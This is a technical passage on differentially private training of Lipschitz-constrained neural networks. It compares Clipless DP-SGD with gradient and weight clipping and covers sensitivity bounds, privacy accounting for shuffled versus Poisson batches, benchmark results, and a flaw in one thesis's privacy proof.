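Limiting only one factor helps less. *StraightDP* (Che, Xu and Wu, 2026) cites Clipless DP-SGD but limits only the activations. Its image generator, a transformer, shrinks any vector longer than a fixed length to that length between blocks. This made gradient lengths more similar across records, and in the version that works directly on pixels, the gain in accuracy grew as the privacy noise increased. But large weights can still lengthen h without limit, so *StraightDP* keeps DP-SGD's clipping.

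The gradient bound for a convolution needs an extra factor because the layer uses the same weights at many positions. With a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, each input value appears in up to nine patches, so the squared lengths of all the patches add up to at most 9‖a‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient for the kernel has length at most 3‖h‖ · ‖a‖, three times the bound for a dense layer.

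### The two algorithms

The first algorithm computes the sensitivities. Béthune and colleagues call it backpropagation for bounds because it resembles ordinary gradient computation, but with a single length in place of each vector.

1. Start with the input bound X₀. Going from the first layer to the last, compute X_d, the longest output that layer d can produce from an input of length at most X_{d−1}. For a layer without a bias, X_d = l_d · X_{d−1}.
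2. Set G = L/b, where b is the batch size. This limits how long one record's contribution to the gradient of the average loss can be at the logits.
3. Going from the last layer to the first, compute the sensitivity Δ_d by multiplying G by the layer's largest possible response to its own weights. For a dense layer, Δ_d = G · X_{d−1}.
4. Before moving down to the next layer, multiply G by l_d.

No training record enters this calculation, so its running time does not depend on the batch size. Training then repeats the second algorithm until the privacy budget runs out:

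1. Compute the sensitivities Δ₁, …, Δ_D from the current weights.
2. Sample a batch of records.
3. Compute the average gradient of the batch for each layer, in one ordinary backward pass.
4. Add normal noise with standard deviation σΔ_d to each coordinate of layer d's average gradient, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Move the weights a small distance against the noisy gradient.
6. Project the weights back into the permitted set.
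7. Add the step to the privacy accountant's total and report the new ε.

DP-SGD differs most from Clipless DP-SGD in the third step, where it must compute the length of every record's gradient. Clipless DP-SGD doesn't need these lengths, so it can use the fast batch computation of ordinary training.

The sensitivities can depend on the current weights without loss of privacy, because those weights come from earlier noisy updates. *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) uses this in a related method that limits the weights instead of clipping gradients. The method sets the noise by the largest gradient norm possible at the current weights, rather than the largest possible at any permitted weights. Suppose three layers may each have norm up to 1, but the first currently has norm 0.5. The bounds for the second and third layers are then half as large, and so is their noise. Orthogonal layers gain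 nothing, since their norms are always 1.

### A network with three layers

An example network has three dense layers without biases, each with norm 1. Its inputs have length at most 1, and it is trained with the cross-entropy loss on batches of 512 records. The activations between the layers, such as GroupSort, have Lipschitz constant 1 and return zero for zero, so they do not change the bounds.

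In the forward pass, X₁, X₂ and X₃ are all 1. At the logits, G = √2/512, or about 0.00276. G stays the same through the backward pass, so each layer has a sensitivity of about 0.00276. The whole network's gradient is the three layers' gradients joined into one vector, so its sensitivity is √3 × 0.00276, or about 0.00478.

A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, so at σ = 1 its noise vector has a length of about √65,536 × 0.00276 = 0.71. The layer's average gradient has a length of at most √2 ≈ 1.41 and is usually much shorter, because the gradients of different records partly cancel. Doubling the batch size would halve the noise without changing the limit on the average gradient.

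### The effect of depth

If all D layers have the same constant K and no biases, every layer's gradient is at most L · X₀ · K^(D−1) long, and the whole gradient is at most

L · X₀ · √D · K^(D−1).

Béthune and colleagues prove a theorem, covering networks with biases as well, that distinguishes the cases of K above, equal to and below 1.

When K is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth. With 20 layers of norm 1.5, each layer's bound is 1.5¹⁹, or about 2,200, times its value for layers of norm 1, and the noise grows by the same factor. Real gradients might grow too, but they come close to the bound only if every layer stretches both the record and the gradient as much as possible.

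When K is below 1, the noise shrinks, but so does the network's output. With 20 layers of norm 0.9 and inputs of length at most 1, the logits form a vector of length at most 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. With two classes, the network can then give the correct class a probability of at most about 54%. As depth increases, the output becomes almost independent of the input, so training can do little to improve the predictions.

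When K is 1, the bound for each layer does not change with depth, and the bound for the whole gradient grows only as √D, so going from 3 layers to 20 multiplies it by about 2.6.

For bias-free networks with activations such as GroupSort, changing K has the same effect on the output as changing the loss's temperature. In a 20-layer network, multiplying every weight matrix by 1.5 multiplies the output by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. A trainer who wants larger logits can therefore keep K = 1 and rescale the logits once at the end, which makes the effect on the noise easier to control.

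Biases make the bound grow faster with depth. If each bias vector has length at most B and K = 1, the input to layer d can be as long as X₀ + (d − 1)B. With X₀ = B = 1 and 20 layers, the last layer's weights have 20 times the sensitivity of the first layer's. The bound for the whole gradient grows as D^(3/2). The projection also has to limit the biases. The example network in Algue-Rythme's library leaves biases out because the software handles only one array of weights per layer.

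### Keeping real gradients close to the bound

The noise depends on the upper bound on gradient length, so training works best when real gradients are close to that bound. As with input gradients, a norm of 1 is not enough to ensure this. Suppose each of 20 such layers shrinks the vectors passing through it to 90% of their length, both forward and backward. At layer d, the record has shrunk d − 1 times and the gradient 20 − d times. Every layer's gradient is therefore 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, of the bound, and the noise is about seven times larger than gradients of this length require.

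Gradient-norm-preserving networks avoid this loss. If every matrix is square and orthogonal and every activation only sorts its inputs, ‖a‖ equals ‖x‖ at every layer, and ‖h‖ equals the length of the gradient at the logits. The length of each layer's gradient is then exactly ‖a‖‖h‖, which is below the bound only if the record is shorter than X₀ or the gradient at the logits is shorter than L. Layers that change the number of coordinates can still lose some length.

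The trainer can reduce unnecessary noise by capping or equalizing the lengths of the records. An MNIST image could have a length of 28, but the root-mean-square length of the images is about 9.4. Setting the length bound X₀ to 28 would therefore add about three times the noise that a typical image requires. Setting X₀ to 9.4 and shortening longer images would remove most of the excess. Rescaling every image to the same length would remove all of it but lose some information about brightness. Multiplying the whole dataset by a constant would not help, since the gradients and the noise would change together.

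The slope of the loss is harder to control, because it falls as training succeeds. In a two-class problem, a record whose correct class has probability 0.9 has a logit gradient of length 0.1 × √2, a tenth of the limit. Towards the end of training, most records may contribute little, but the noise does not shrink, because it is still scaled for a record that the network gets completely wrong.

A higher temperature widens the gap between the gradient bound and the actual gradients of correctly classified records. If the loss multiplies the logits by τ, its Lipschitz constant rises from √2 to τ√2. For a single score f and label y = ±1, the loss log(1 + e^(−τyf)) has a slope of at most τ. When yf = 0.5, the slope is 38% of that maximum at τ = 1 but less than 0.005% at τ = 20. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues found in earlier work that 1-Lipschitz classifiers need a high temperature to fit difficult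 records, so choosing the temperature involves a trade-off between accuracy and privacy.

Some other losses have slopes that stay close to their upper bound. The loss of a Wasserstein critic, −yf, has slope 1 at every score, but it rewards a wide average margin more than correct answers. The hinge loss, max(0, m − yf), has slope 1 for records with a margin below m and 0 for the rest. Adding α times the hinge loss to the critic's loss gives a Lipschitz constant of 1 + α and puts more weight on records near the boundary. A loss based on the angle between the output and a target vector needs more care because its slope is inversely proportional to the output's length, so it is unbounded near zero. Squared error is usable when outputs and labels are bounded. If both lie between −1 and 1, its slope is at most 4.

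### Clipping at the logits

In DP-SGD, the trainer can reduce the noise by lowering the clipping threshold, but basic Clipless DP-SGD has no such setting. Béthune and colleagues therefore offer an option to clip each record's gradient with respect to the logits to a length C below L. With ten classes, this vector has only ten entries, so clipping it takes very little time or memory. The software then backpropagates the clipped vectors in one ordinary backward pass and calculates the bounds starting from C/b instead of L/b. In the three-layer example, C = 0.1 would reduce the noise by a factor of 14.

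Clipping the slope of the loss reintroduces some bias. With two classes and a single score f, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to f has size p, the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. Clipping caps this size at C, which is equivalent to training on a different loss. The new loss matches cross-entropy where p is below C and continues as a straight line where p is above C. Training therefore puts less weight on the records that the network gets most wrong.

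A small C can change the loss drastically. If inputs have length at most 1 and the network is 1-Lipschitz and returns zero for zero, its output f lies between −1 and 1. The probability p is then at least 0.27, so any C up to 0.27 clips every record. The loss becomes linear over this whole range, and training maximises the average margin, as a Wasserstein critic does.

In some networks, this bias is the same as DP-SGD's. Suppose the network preserves lengths exactly in both the forward and backward passes, and all inputs have length X₀. Each record's full gradient is then √D · X₀ times as long as its gradient at the logits. Clipping the logit gradient to C therefore shortens each full gradient by the same factor as DP-SGD with a threshold of C√D · X₀. In this case, clipping at the logits needs less computation than DP-SGD but doesn't reduce the bias.

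### Noise for each layer or for the whole network

The training algorithm adds a different amount of noise to each layer. The trainer can instead combine the layers' sensitivities into Δ = √(Δ₁² + … + Δ_D²) and add noise with standard deviation σΔ to every coordinate of the gradient.

With the same σ, these options give different privacy guarantees. Under per-layer noise, one record can change every layer's gradient by up to that layer's full sensitivity Δ_d. As with the hospital's repeated answers, the combined effect grows with the square root of the number of releases, so releasing all D layers with multiplier σ is equivalent to a single Gaussian release with multiplier σ/√D. The example settings in Algue-Rythme's library use per-layer noise with σ = 4. The example network has four layers with weights, so its overall multiplier is 2. Using 4 in the privacy accounting would give an ε that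 is too small.

If all layers have the same sensitivity, the two options add the same amount of noise for the same privacy guarantee. In the three-layer network, an overall noise multiplier of 1 requires a standard deviation of 0.00478 with either option.

Global and per-layer noise differ when layers have different sensitivities. Suppose a 3 × 3 convolution has sensitivity 3 and two dense layers each have sensitivity 1. For an overall noise multiplier of 1, global noise has a standard deviation of √11, or about 3.3, in every layer. Per-layer noise uses a multiplier of √3 in each layer, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.2 in the convolution and 1.7 in each dense layer. If the dense layers hold most of the weights, as they often do in small image classifiers, the total noise vector is shorter with per-layer noise.

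### Which datasets count as neighbours

In the main text, Béthune and colleagues start the sensitivity calculation from L/b, which is correct for adding or removing one record when the divisor b is fixed. In the appendix, they define neighbouring datasets by replacing one record, so they use 2L/b. Under this definition, each layer's sensitivity in the three-layer example rises to 0.00552 and the whole network's to 0.00957.

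Both versions are valid, but the trainer has to use one throughout. Someone who takes L/b from the main text but states the guarantee for replaced records adds only half the required noise, so a stated noise multiplier of 1 would actually be 0.5.

One algorithm in the appendix also contains the factor 2/b in two consecutive lines, but it belongs in only one. With a batch size of 512, applying it twice would make the noise 256 times too small.

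### Norms above their stated limit

The guarantee also assumes that the projection keeps every layer within its limit. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, because power iteration can underestimate a norm.

Errors in the layers' norms multiply across the network. If each of 20 layers has a true norm of 1.01 instead of 1, every layer's gradient bound is too low by a factor of 1.01¹⁹, or about 1.21. The real noise multiplier is then 0.83 instead of the reported 1. Measuring the norms more accurately after training would not help, because the noise has already been added to the gradients.

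Orthogonal weights make large errors in power iteration less likely. An exactly orthogonal square matrix preserves the length of every vector, so power iteration gives the correct spectral norm from any starting point. But each update adds noise to the matrix, so the next projection starts from a matrix that is only roughly orthogonal.

The trainer can close this gap without changing the rest of the method. The trainer can either follow the division with Björck iteration, which corrects norms slightly above 1, or compute a guaranteed upper bound on each norm after the projection and use it as l_d. The method's bounds remain valid for constants slightly above 1, and the noise increases accordingly.

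For convolutions, the example network in Algue-Rythme's library orthogonalises the rearranged kernel, so a valid bound must also account for the overlap between patches.

### Shuffled batches

The other weak point is the privacy accounting. Béthune and colleagues compute ε as if every batch were a Poisson sample, in which each record enters each batch independently, but they acknowledge that their training shuffles the data and splits it into equal-sized batches. The same mismatch is common in DP-SGD. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) explains that ordinary training already uses shuffling, so developers can add privacy to existing software without redesigning it.

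Poisson sampling can give a much smaller ε than shuffling with the same noise. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, compared the two for one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with δ = 0.000001. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling and at least 10.99 for shuffling. Processing the records in a fixed order gives almost the same ε as shuffling them, so shuffling adds practically no protection in this case. With a multiplier of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

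The problem comes from the fixed batch size. Suppose each gradient is a single number, 1 for Alice's record and −1 for every other record. Every batch of 512 records sums to −512, except the one containing Alice's record, which sums to −510. If a blank record with gradient zero takes her place, that batch sums to −511. In both cases the batch's sum differs from the others, which helps an observer find the batch and then check whether its sum is −510 or −511. Under Poisson sampling, Alice's record enters each batch independently of the others, so an observer can't use information about the other records in a batch to tell whether hers is there.

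This example uses a third definition of neighbouring datasets, called zero-out, in which a blank replaces one record. Chua and colleagues use it because the fixed batches require a constant number of records. For Clipless DP-SGD, zero-out gives the same sensitivity as adding or removing a record.

A weaker guarantee holds for shuffled training. Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling is at least as private as a fixed order. In a fixed order, each record appears once per pass, so E passes with multiplier σ are equivalent to one Gaussian release with multiplier σ/√E. Training the library's example network, which has an overall multiplier of 2, for ten passes gives an equivalent multiplier of 0.63. With δ = 0.00001, the exact formula of Balle and Wang then gives ε of about 7.5. For 60,000 records in batches of 512, Poisson accounting would give an ε below 1.

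Another solution is to change how batches are sampled. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives a tight analysis of random allocation, which places each record in one randomly chosen batch per pass. After E passes of M batches each, the departure from perfect privacy allowed by this guarantee is on the order of E/√M, compared with √(E/M) for Poisson sampling, so the guarantee weakens faster over many passes. Every sampling scheme still requires noise. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* proves a worst-case limit on DP-SGD with shuffling that also holds, up to a constant factor, for Poisson sampling.

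True Poisson sampling is also practical, even though much training software handles its varying batch sizes badly. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) set a maximum batch size somewhat above the expected size. They pad smaller batches with zero-weight dummy records and randomly drop records from the rare batches that are too large, with a small correction to the privacy analysis.

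The sensitivity of L/b in Clipless DP-SGD assumes that the trainer divides the summed gradients by a fixed b, but training software usually averages over however many records the batch contains. If a Poisson batch held 450 records instead of the expected 512, dividing by 450 would give each record about 14% more influence than the noise was calibrated for. The trainer should divide by the expected batch size, whatever the actual batch size is.

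Switching to Poisson sampling should have little effect on accuracy. Chua and colleagues trained models by DP-SGD with shuffled and Poisson-sampled batches and found that the models performed about equally well at the same noise multiplier. At the same ε, Poisson sampling did better under strong privacy, even though they used an optimistic estimate of shuffling's privacy loss.

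## How training with built-in bounds has performed

Clipless DP-SGD scales its noise to the largest gradient norm that the network's structure allows, though actual gradients may be much smaller. Béthune and colleagues tested the method on tabular datasets and small images. It came close to clipped DP-SGD on most of the tabular datasets but fell far behind the best clipped training on CIFAR-10.

### Tabular data

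The nine tabular datasets come from ADBench, a collection of tasks in which a model must pick out anomalous records. Béthune and colleagues trained small fully connected networks with ε = 1 and δ between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, depending on dataset size. They tried many settings for each method and reported the best validation score. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a random anomaly above a random ordinary record, so guessing gives 50%.

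| Dataset | Records | AUROC, clipped | AUROC, Clipless | Seconds, clipped | Seconds, Clipless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 39,627 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 159.1 | 11.3 |
| campaign | 32,950 | 90.0 | 82.2 | 155.6 | 11.8 |
| celeba | 162,079 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 41.1 | 34.6 |
| census | 239,428 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 820.0 | 79.8 |
| donors | 495,460 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 257.9 | 90.2 |
| magic | 15,216 | 90.7 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 56.0 |
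| shuttle | 39,277 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 11.1 | 6.8 |
| skin | 196,045 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 54.2 | 40.2 |
| yeast | 1,187 | 66.8 | 75.1 | 22.1 | 5.6 |

On seven of the nine datasets, the two methods were within about one point of each other. The other two differences are large. Clipless DP-SGD led on the yeast data, but luck could explain much of that lead because only a few hundred records were left for validation. Its deficit on the campaign data is probably real, since thousands of records were available to measure it. Neither method's ε includes the privacy loss from searching for good settings.

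The Clipless runs used the optional clipping at the logits, with the threshold set at the 90th percentile of the logit gradients' lengths, so about a tenth of the records had their gradients shortened.

### Accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10

A network trained by Clipless DP-SGD has a known Lipschitz constant with respect to its input, so it can also certify that sufficiently small changes to an image won't change its prediction. The certificate depends only on the trained weights and the image being classified, so it uses no additional privacy budget. Béthune and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 20 and δ = 0.00001, without pretraining or data augmentation, and varied the temperature of the loss.

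The table gives percentages. In these experiments the temperature divides the logits, so a low temperature, like a high τ in the earlier formulas, favours accuracy over wide margins. The last two columns describe membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether an image was in the training set. The advantage is the share of training images that the attacker correctly flags minus the share of other images that it wrongly flags.

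| Temperature | Accuracy | Certified, 1/255 | Certified, 4/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Certified, 16/255 | Attack AUROC | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.8 | 23.9 |
| 0.22 | 44.4 | 39.1 | 24.9 | 11.5 | 0.8 | 50.1 | 15.0 |
| 0.40 | 41.6 | 38.4 | 29.6 | 19.1 | 5.3 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| 0.74 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 30.9 | 24.1 | 13.0 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| 2.77 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 29.3 | 25.9 | 18.8 | 52.5 | 21.3 |
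| 5.40 | 32.5 | 31.4 | 28.8 | 25.5 | 19.7 | 59.7 | 23.6 |

The most accurate network has almost no certified robustness, because its margins are tiny. Accepting 3 points less accuracy raises certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255 from 5.9% to 39.1%. Certifying a fifth of the images at the larger radius of 16/255 means losing about 15 points of accuracy. Trained without differential privacy, LipNeXt certified 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images at more than twice that radius.

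Song, Shokri and Mittal found in 2019 that training a network to resist altered images can make membership inference easier. Béthune and colleagues take their results as a sign that robustness and privacy need not conflict, but the evidence for this is thin. The attacks did about equally well against the least and most robust networks, and worse against those in between. At temperature 0.22, the AUROC is consistent with pure guessing while the advantage is 15%, so the two measures give different estimates of how much the network leaks.

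The formal guarantee does not rule out a nearly perfect attack either, because with ε = 20, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 485 million. Béthune and colleagues tried two fairly simple attacks, and stronger ones might do better.

### Comparison with clipped training

Clipped training had reached much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than Clipless training, with stronger privacy. The tanh network of Papernot and colleagues scored 66.2% at ε = 7.53 in 2020. De, Berrada and colleagues reached 81.4% at ε = 8 without extra data in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022). The best Clipless network scores 34 points below their result, with a much weaker privacy guarantee.

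Part of this difference comes from the training recipe. De and colleagues used a 40-layer Wide-ResNet, very large batches, group normalisation and a running average of the weights. They also trained on several altered copies of each image, such as shifted or mirrored ones. DP-SGD can average the gradients of these copies before clipping, so the copies do not raise an image's sensitivity.

Béthune and colleagues tried the same augmentation with Clipless DP-SGD and saw no improvement. They suggest their networks were too small to learn from the more varied images. Clipless DP-SGD also clips each copy's gradient at the logits before averaging, so averaging does not reduce the clipping's effect.

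They also tried a pretrained image network, MobileNetV2. They kept it fixed, shortened its outputs to a set length, and trained one or two Lipschitz layers on top. Accuracy levelled off at a point that depended on the quality of MobileNetV2's features, because private training could not adjust them.

### How far real gradients fall below the bound

The best Clipless network on CIFAR-10 was an MLP-Mixer with a single mixing block. An MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches and alternates between matrices that mix the channels within each patch and matrices that mix information across patches. Because the patches do not overlap, orthogonal matrices preserve lengths exactly. Lipschitz versions of two standard convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet, did worse. Their convolutions were only approximately orthogonal, which fits the idea that preserving gradient length helps, although the networks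 also differ in other ways.

Even in the MLP-Mixer, most gradients were far below the bound. They reached about 30% to 50% of it in the last layer and less than 10% in the layers inside the mixing block.

Shared weights can explain much of this gap. The mixing block applies the same matrix to many patches, so its gradient is a sum of products, one per patch. The bound covers the case where all these products point the same way. A 32 × 32 image has 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. If their products are equally long and perpendicular to each other, the sum is only 1/√64, or 12.5%, as long as the bound allows. With 2 × 2 patches, the figure is about 6%.

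Béthune and colleagues argue that a gradient at 4% of the bound is still large enough. The noise per record falls as the batch grows, so they calculate that noise and gradient have similar size once the batch exceeds 1/0.04 = 25 records. Their calculation compares the length of the whole gradient with the noise in a single coordinate. A 128 × 128 layer has 16,384 weights, so its whole noise vector is about 128 times as long. With a noise multiplier of 1, the batch would need about 3,200 records for the gradient to be as long as the noise, even if every record's gradient pointed the same way. The CIFAR-10 batches in the paper often held more than 2,500 records, so the noise was probably a serious obstacle.

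Gradients in fully connected networks came closer to the bound. In one network with orthogonal weights, the bound was 78.4 for every layer, and the longest layer gradient at the start of training was 56. In another, the bound for the whole gradient was 135.7, and the longest one observed was 73. Most records have gradients shorter than these maxima, especially once the network classifies the records correctly.

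Power iteration and rounding errors can make the calculated bound too low, so Béthune and colleagues measured the actual gradient lengths after every pass through the data. They never found one above the bound. But the longest observed gradient was 73 and the bound was 135.7, so a bound 40% lower would also have passed. The check can detect large errors, but it cannot confirm that the bound covers every permitted record.

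To separate the effect of the network from the effect of the noise, they also trained gradient-norm-preserving networks with ordinary DP-SGD. Training was slow because it required both clipping each record's gradient and keeping the weights orthogonal. This severely limited the number of passes through the data, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

### Speed and memory

Clipless DP-SGD's clearest advantage is speed with large batches. Béthune and colleagues timed convolutional networks with 130,000 to 2 million weights on CIFAR-10, using a GPU with 48 GB of memory. Clipless DP-SGD took less time per batch than three libraries for clipped training (TensorFlow Privacy, Opacus and Optax) and could handle larger batches.

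Clipped training has to compute the length of every record's gradient, so its extra work grows with the batch size. The extra work in Clipless DP-SGD is mostly the projection, which uses only the weights. For a 512 × 512 layer, 15 rounds of Björck iteration take about 4 billion multiplications, whatever the batch size. If each record enters the layer as one vector, ordinary training takes about 0.8 million multiplications per record. The projection therefore takes ten times as much work as ordinary training for a batch of 512 records, but half as much for a batch of 10,000. Clipless DP-SGD also needs no memory for individual gradients.

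This timing test left out ghost clipping and book-keeping, the methods that avoid storing every record's gradient. Béthune and colleagues compare them with Clipless DP-SGD only through formulas for time and memory. The formulas confirm that the extra work of ghost clipping and book-keeping grows with batch size, but do not show which method is faster in practice.

On the tabular datasets, Clipless DP-SGD was between 1.2 and 14 times as fast, but these figures also call for caution because the two methods ran in different software and each figure is an average over runs with different settings.

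### Weight clipping at the current norms

*DP-SGD with weight clipping*, by Antoine Barczewski and Jan Ramon, keeps the calculated gradient bound but relaxes the constraint on the weights. Clipless DP-SGD usually holds every layer's norm at 1. Weight clipping shrinks a layer's weights only when their norm exceeds a limit C, set between 1 and 15 in the experiments. It calculates the noise from the layers' current norms, so a layer with a norm below C can lower the noise in the other layers.

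The method also permits group normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a group of values and divides by their standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation close to zero would make this layer extremely steep, so Barczewski and Ramon never divide by less than a chosen number α, which limits the slope to 1/α.

Two omissions in the published algorithm could make the noise too small. The algorithm calculates the maximum length of a layer's output by multiplying the maximum input length by the layer's weight norm, which leaves out the bias. For a convolution, it also leaves out the factor for overlapping patches, which the paper includes elsewhere. Leaving out this factor is harmless only if the software measures the norm of the full convolution and not just of the kernel.

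The other problem is the privacy accounting. The algorithm adds separate noise to each layer, but the paper says its accounting is the same as DP-SGD's. If the accountant treats the layers as one release with multiplier σ, the reported ε is too small, as it would be for per-layer noise in Clipless DP-SGD.

### What the paper proves about bias

Barczewski and Ramon illustrate the bias of gradient clipping with a straight-line regression in which 10% of the points have large positive errors. With a clipping threshold of 1, training settles about 0.94 below the true line. (The paper gives the shift the opposite sign.)

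On two real datasets, Dropout and Adult Income, the average clipped gradient became shorter as training went on, and its distance from the true average grew. By the end, clipping still affected a large share of the gradients, even with the best settings found.

The paper on weight clipping states a theorem that if training without noise converges, it converges to a local optimum among the permitted weights. The proof treats shrinking the weights as a projection onto the permitted set. This is correct when the limit applies to the Euclidean norm of all the weights in a layer, but not when it applies to the spectral norm, which the paper uses to describe its method.

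Suppose a layer has the weight matrix diag(w₁, w₂), its spectral norm may be at most 1, and the loss is

½(w₁ − 2)² + ½(w₂ − 1)².

The best permitted weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Every training step pushes w₁ above 1, and the method then divides the whole matrix by its norm, which shrinks w₂ too. Training stops at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5 because a step of size η multiplies both weights by 1 + η and the division exactly reverses it. A true projection would reduce only w₁ and let w₂ reach 1. Weight clipping with spectral norms therefore has its own bias, even without noise.

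### Results for weight clipping

Barczewski and Ramon compared weight clipping with clipped DP-SGD on seven tabular datasets, using networks with at most 2,120 weights and δ = 1/n for n records. They also tested a version that scales every layer to norm C. The table gives percent accuracy without group normalisation.

| Dataset | ε | Clipped DP-SGD | Weight clipping | Fixed norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
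| Adult Income | 0.414 | 82.4 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| Android | 1.273 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 94.5 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.672 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| Default Credit | 1.442 | 80.9 | 81.6 | 79.2 |
| Dropout | 1.326 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 73.6 |
| German Credit | 3.852 | 73.5 | 74.6 | 76.8 or 68.0 |
| Nursery | 1.432 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 89.0 |

Weight clipping did better than gradient clipping on all seven datasets, though by about one point or less on four of them. The fixed-norm version did worse than both on six datasets. Its score on the seventh, German Credit, is unclear because the paper gives 76.8% in one place and 68.0% in another. These results support using the current norms. However, if the possible accounting error makes the reported ε too small for weight clipping, the comparison gives it an unfair advantage that could account for the smaller gains.

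Barczewski and Ramon conclude that group normalisation does not help on tabular data, but in their results on the Breast Cancer dataset it raised accuracy from 79.8% to 92.4% with weight clipping and from 77.3% to 81.3% with clipped DP-SGD. The dataset has only 569 records, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

Without group normalisation, weight clipping matched or outperformed clipped DP-SGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using convolutional networks with 83,000 to 133,000 weights. Group normalisation helped both methods, and helped weight clipping more on every dataset except CIFAR-10. Weight clipping was slightly slower than clipped DP-SGD, which Barczewski and Ramon attribute to software that still processed each record separately.

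### Scaling by the largest input in the batch

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Differentially private machine learning*, Barczewski (2025) writes that earlier methods based on Lipschitz constraints had not matched clipped DP-SGD. Barczewski attributes this to the worst-case bound on each layer's input, which can grow with depth. In a Clipless network with norms of 1 and no biases, the bound does not grow, but it can still be much larger than the actual inputs.

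The thesis and a version of the paper use a different form of weight clipping. For each layer, this method divides the sum of the gradients by the length of the longest input in the current batch. It then adds noise based only on the slope of the loss and the norms of the layers above.

| Step | Clipless DP-SGD | Weight clipping, first form | Weight clipping, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint after an update | Norm of 1, usually orthogonal | Norm of at most C | Norm of at most C |
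| Layer norms used in the bound | Fixed limit, usually 1 | Current norms | Current norms |
| Longest input to a layer | Worst case for any permitted record | Worst case at the current norms | Longest in the current batch |
| Batches | Shuffled | Poisson sampling | Poisson sampling |
| Normalisation layers | Subtract the mean only | Group normalisation, slope at most 1/α | Group normalisation, slope at most 1 |

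With this change, Barczewski could train much larger networks. The thesis lists 8,944,266 weights for its Wide-ResNet, compared with 93,184 for the CIFAR-10 network of Béthune and colleagues. Barczewski also adopted the training recipe of De and colleagues, which uses several altered copies of each image. The thesis reports higher accuracy than the best clipped training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a lead over Clipless DP-SGD that widens on harder tasks. It also reports faster training than clipped DP-SGD, especially with large batches.

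However, the privacy proof for this method has a serious gap. The longest input in a batch depends on the private records, so adding one record can change the divisor and rescale every other record's gradient.

Suppose a batch has 511 records, each with a layer input of length 1 and a gradient of length 1, and all the gradients point the same way. Their sum has length 511, and dividing by the length of the longest input leaves it unchanged. Adding a record with an input of length 10 and a gradient of length 10 in the same direction raises the sum to 521 but also raises the divisor to 10, so the result falls to 52.1. The method adds enough noise to hide a change of 1, but the actual change is about 459.

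The ε values for the thesis's image networks therefore lack a valid proof. The networks' accuracy is not evidence that Lipschitz constraints outperform clipping at the same level of privacy, because much of the noise reduction comes from using private data without accounting for that use. The thesis's results on tabular data are identical to the paper's, so they provide no separate evidence about the new scaling.

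One way to repair the method would be to cap the length of every record's input to each layer at a fixed, public threshold. This operation is 1-Lipschitz, so the bounds on the gradients passing back through the network would still hold. However, the trainer would have to choose another threshold, and setting it too low would distort the network's outputs.

### Two kinds of bias

Béthune and colleagues describe gradient clipping and Lipschitz constraints as introducing different biases. Clipping biases the optimiser by changing the direction of the average gradient. A Lipschitz constraint avoids this but restricts the functions the network can represent. They consider this second bias mild because a 1-Lipschitz network can in principle solve any classification task and also offers robustness certificates.

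Lipschitz networks can be accurate without privacy, which supports part of this argument. The small 1-Lipschitz network that Béthune, Boissin and colleagues tuned for accuracy reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10, so the constraint alone cannot explain why the best Clipless network reached only 47.4%. More likely causes are the noise set by a loose bound and the small networks that Béthune and colleagues used to keep that bound manageable. Neither is a bias in the sense of their argument, but together they seem to matter more than either bias.

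The two biases are also harder to separate in practice. The Clipless experiments clipped the longest logit gradients, which biases the optimiser too. Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm can stop training at the wrong weights, as in the example with diag(w₁, w₂).

Barczewski and Ramon add that a trainer can detect bias from weight limits more easily than bias from gradient clipping. If the norms of the trained weights have reached the limit C, a higher limit might improve the model. To detect bias from gradient clipping, the trainer would have to compare clipped and unclipped gradients, and in federated learning there may be no one who is allowed to see both for every participant. The check on weight norms works for weight clipping because the norms can stay below C. It doesn't work for an orthogonal network, because every norm is at its limit from the start.

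## Transformers and other large models

Researchers have used analytic gradient bounds to privately train only small networks, most of them fully connected or convolutional. Language models and many recent image generators are transformers. A transformer represents a text or an image as a list of vectors called tokens. It alternates between MLP blocks, which apply a small fully connected network to each token separately, and attention blocks, which move information between tokens. Spectral normalisation can limit the norm of every weight matrix, but it does not make the attention blocks Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues name attention as the exception among the standard layers.

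### Why ordinary attention has no Lipschitz constant

An ordinary layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and computes the weights from the tokens themselves:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ V xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp((Q xᵢ)·(K xⱼ)/√d).

Here Q, K and V are trained matrices, d is the length of the list Q xᵢ (called a query), and the weights for each i add up to 1.

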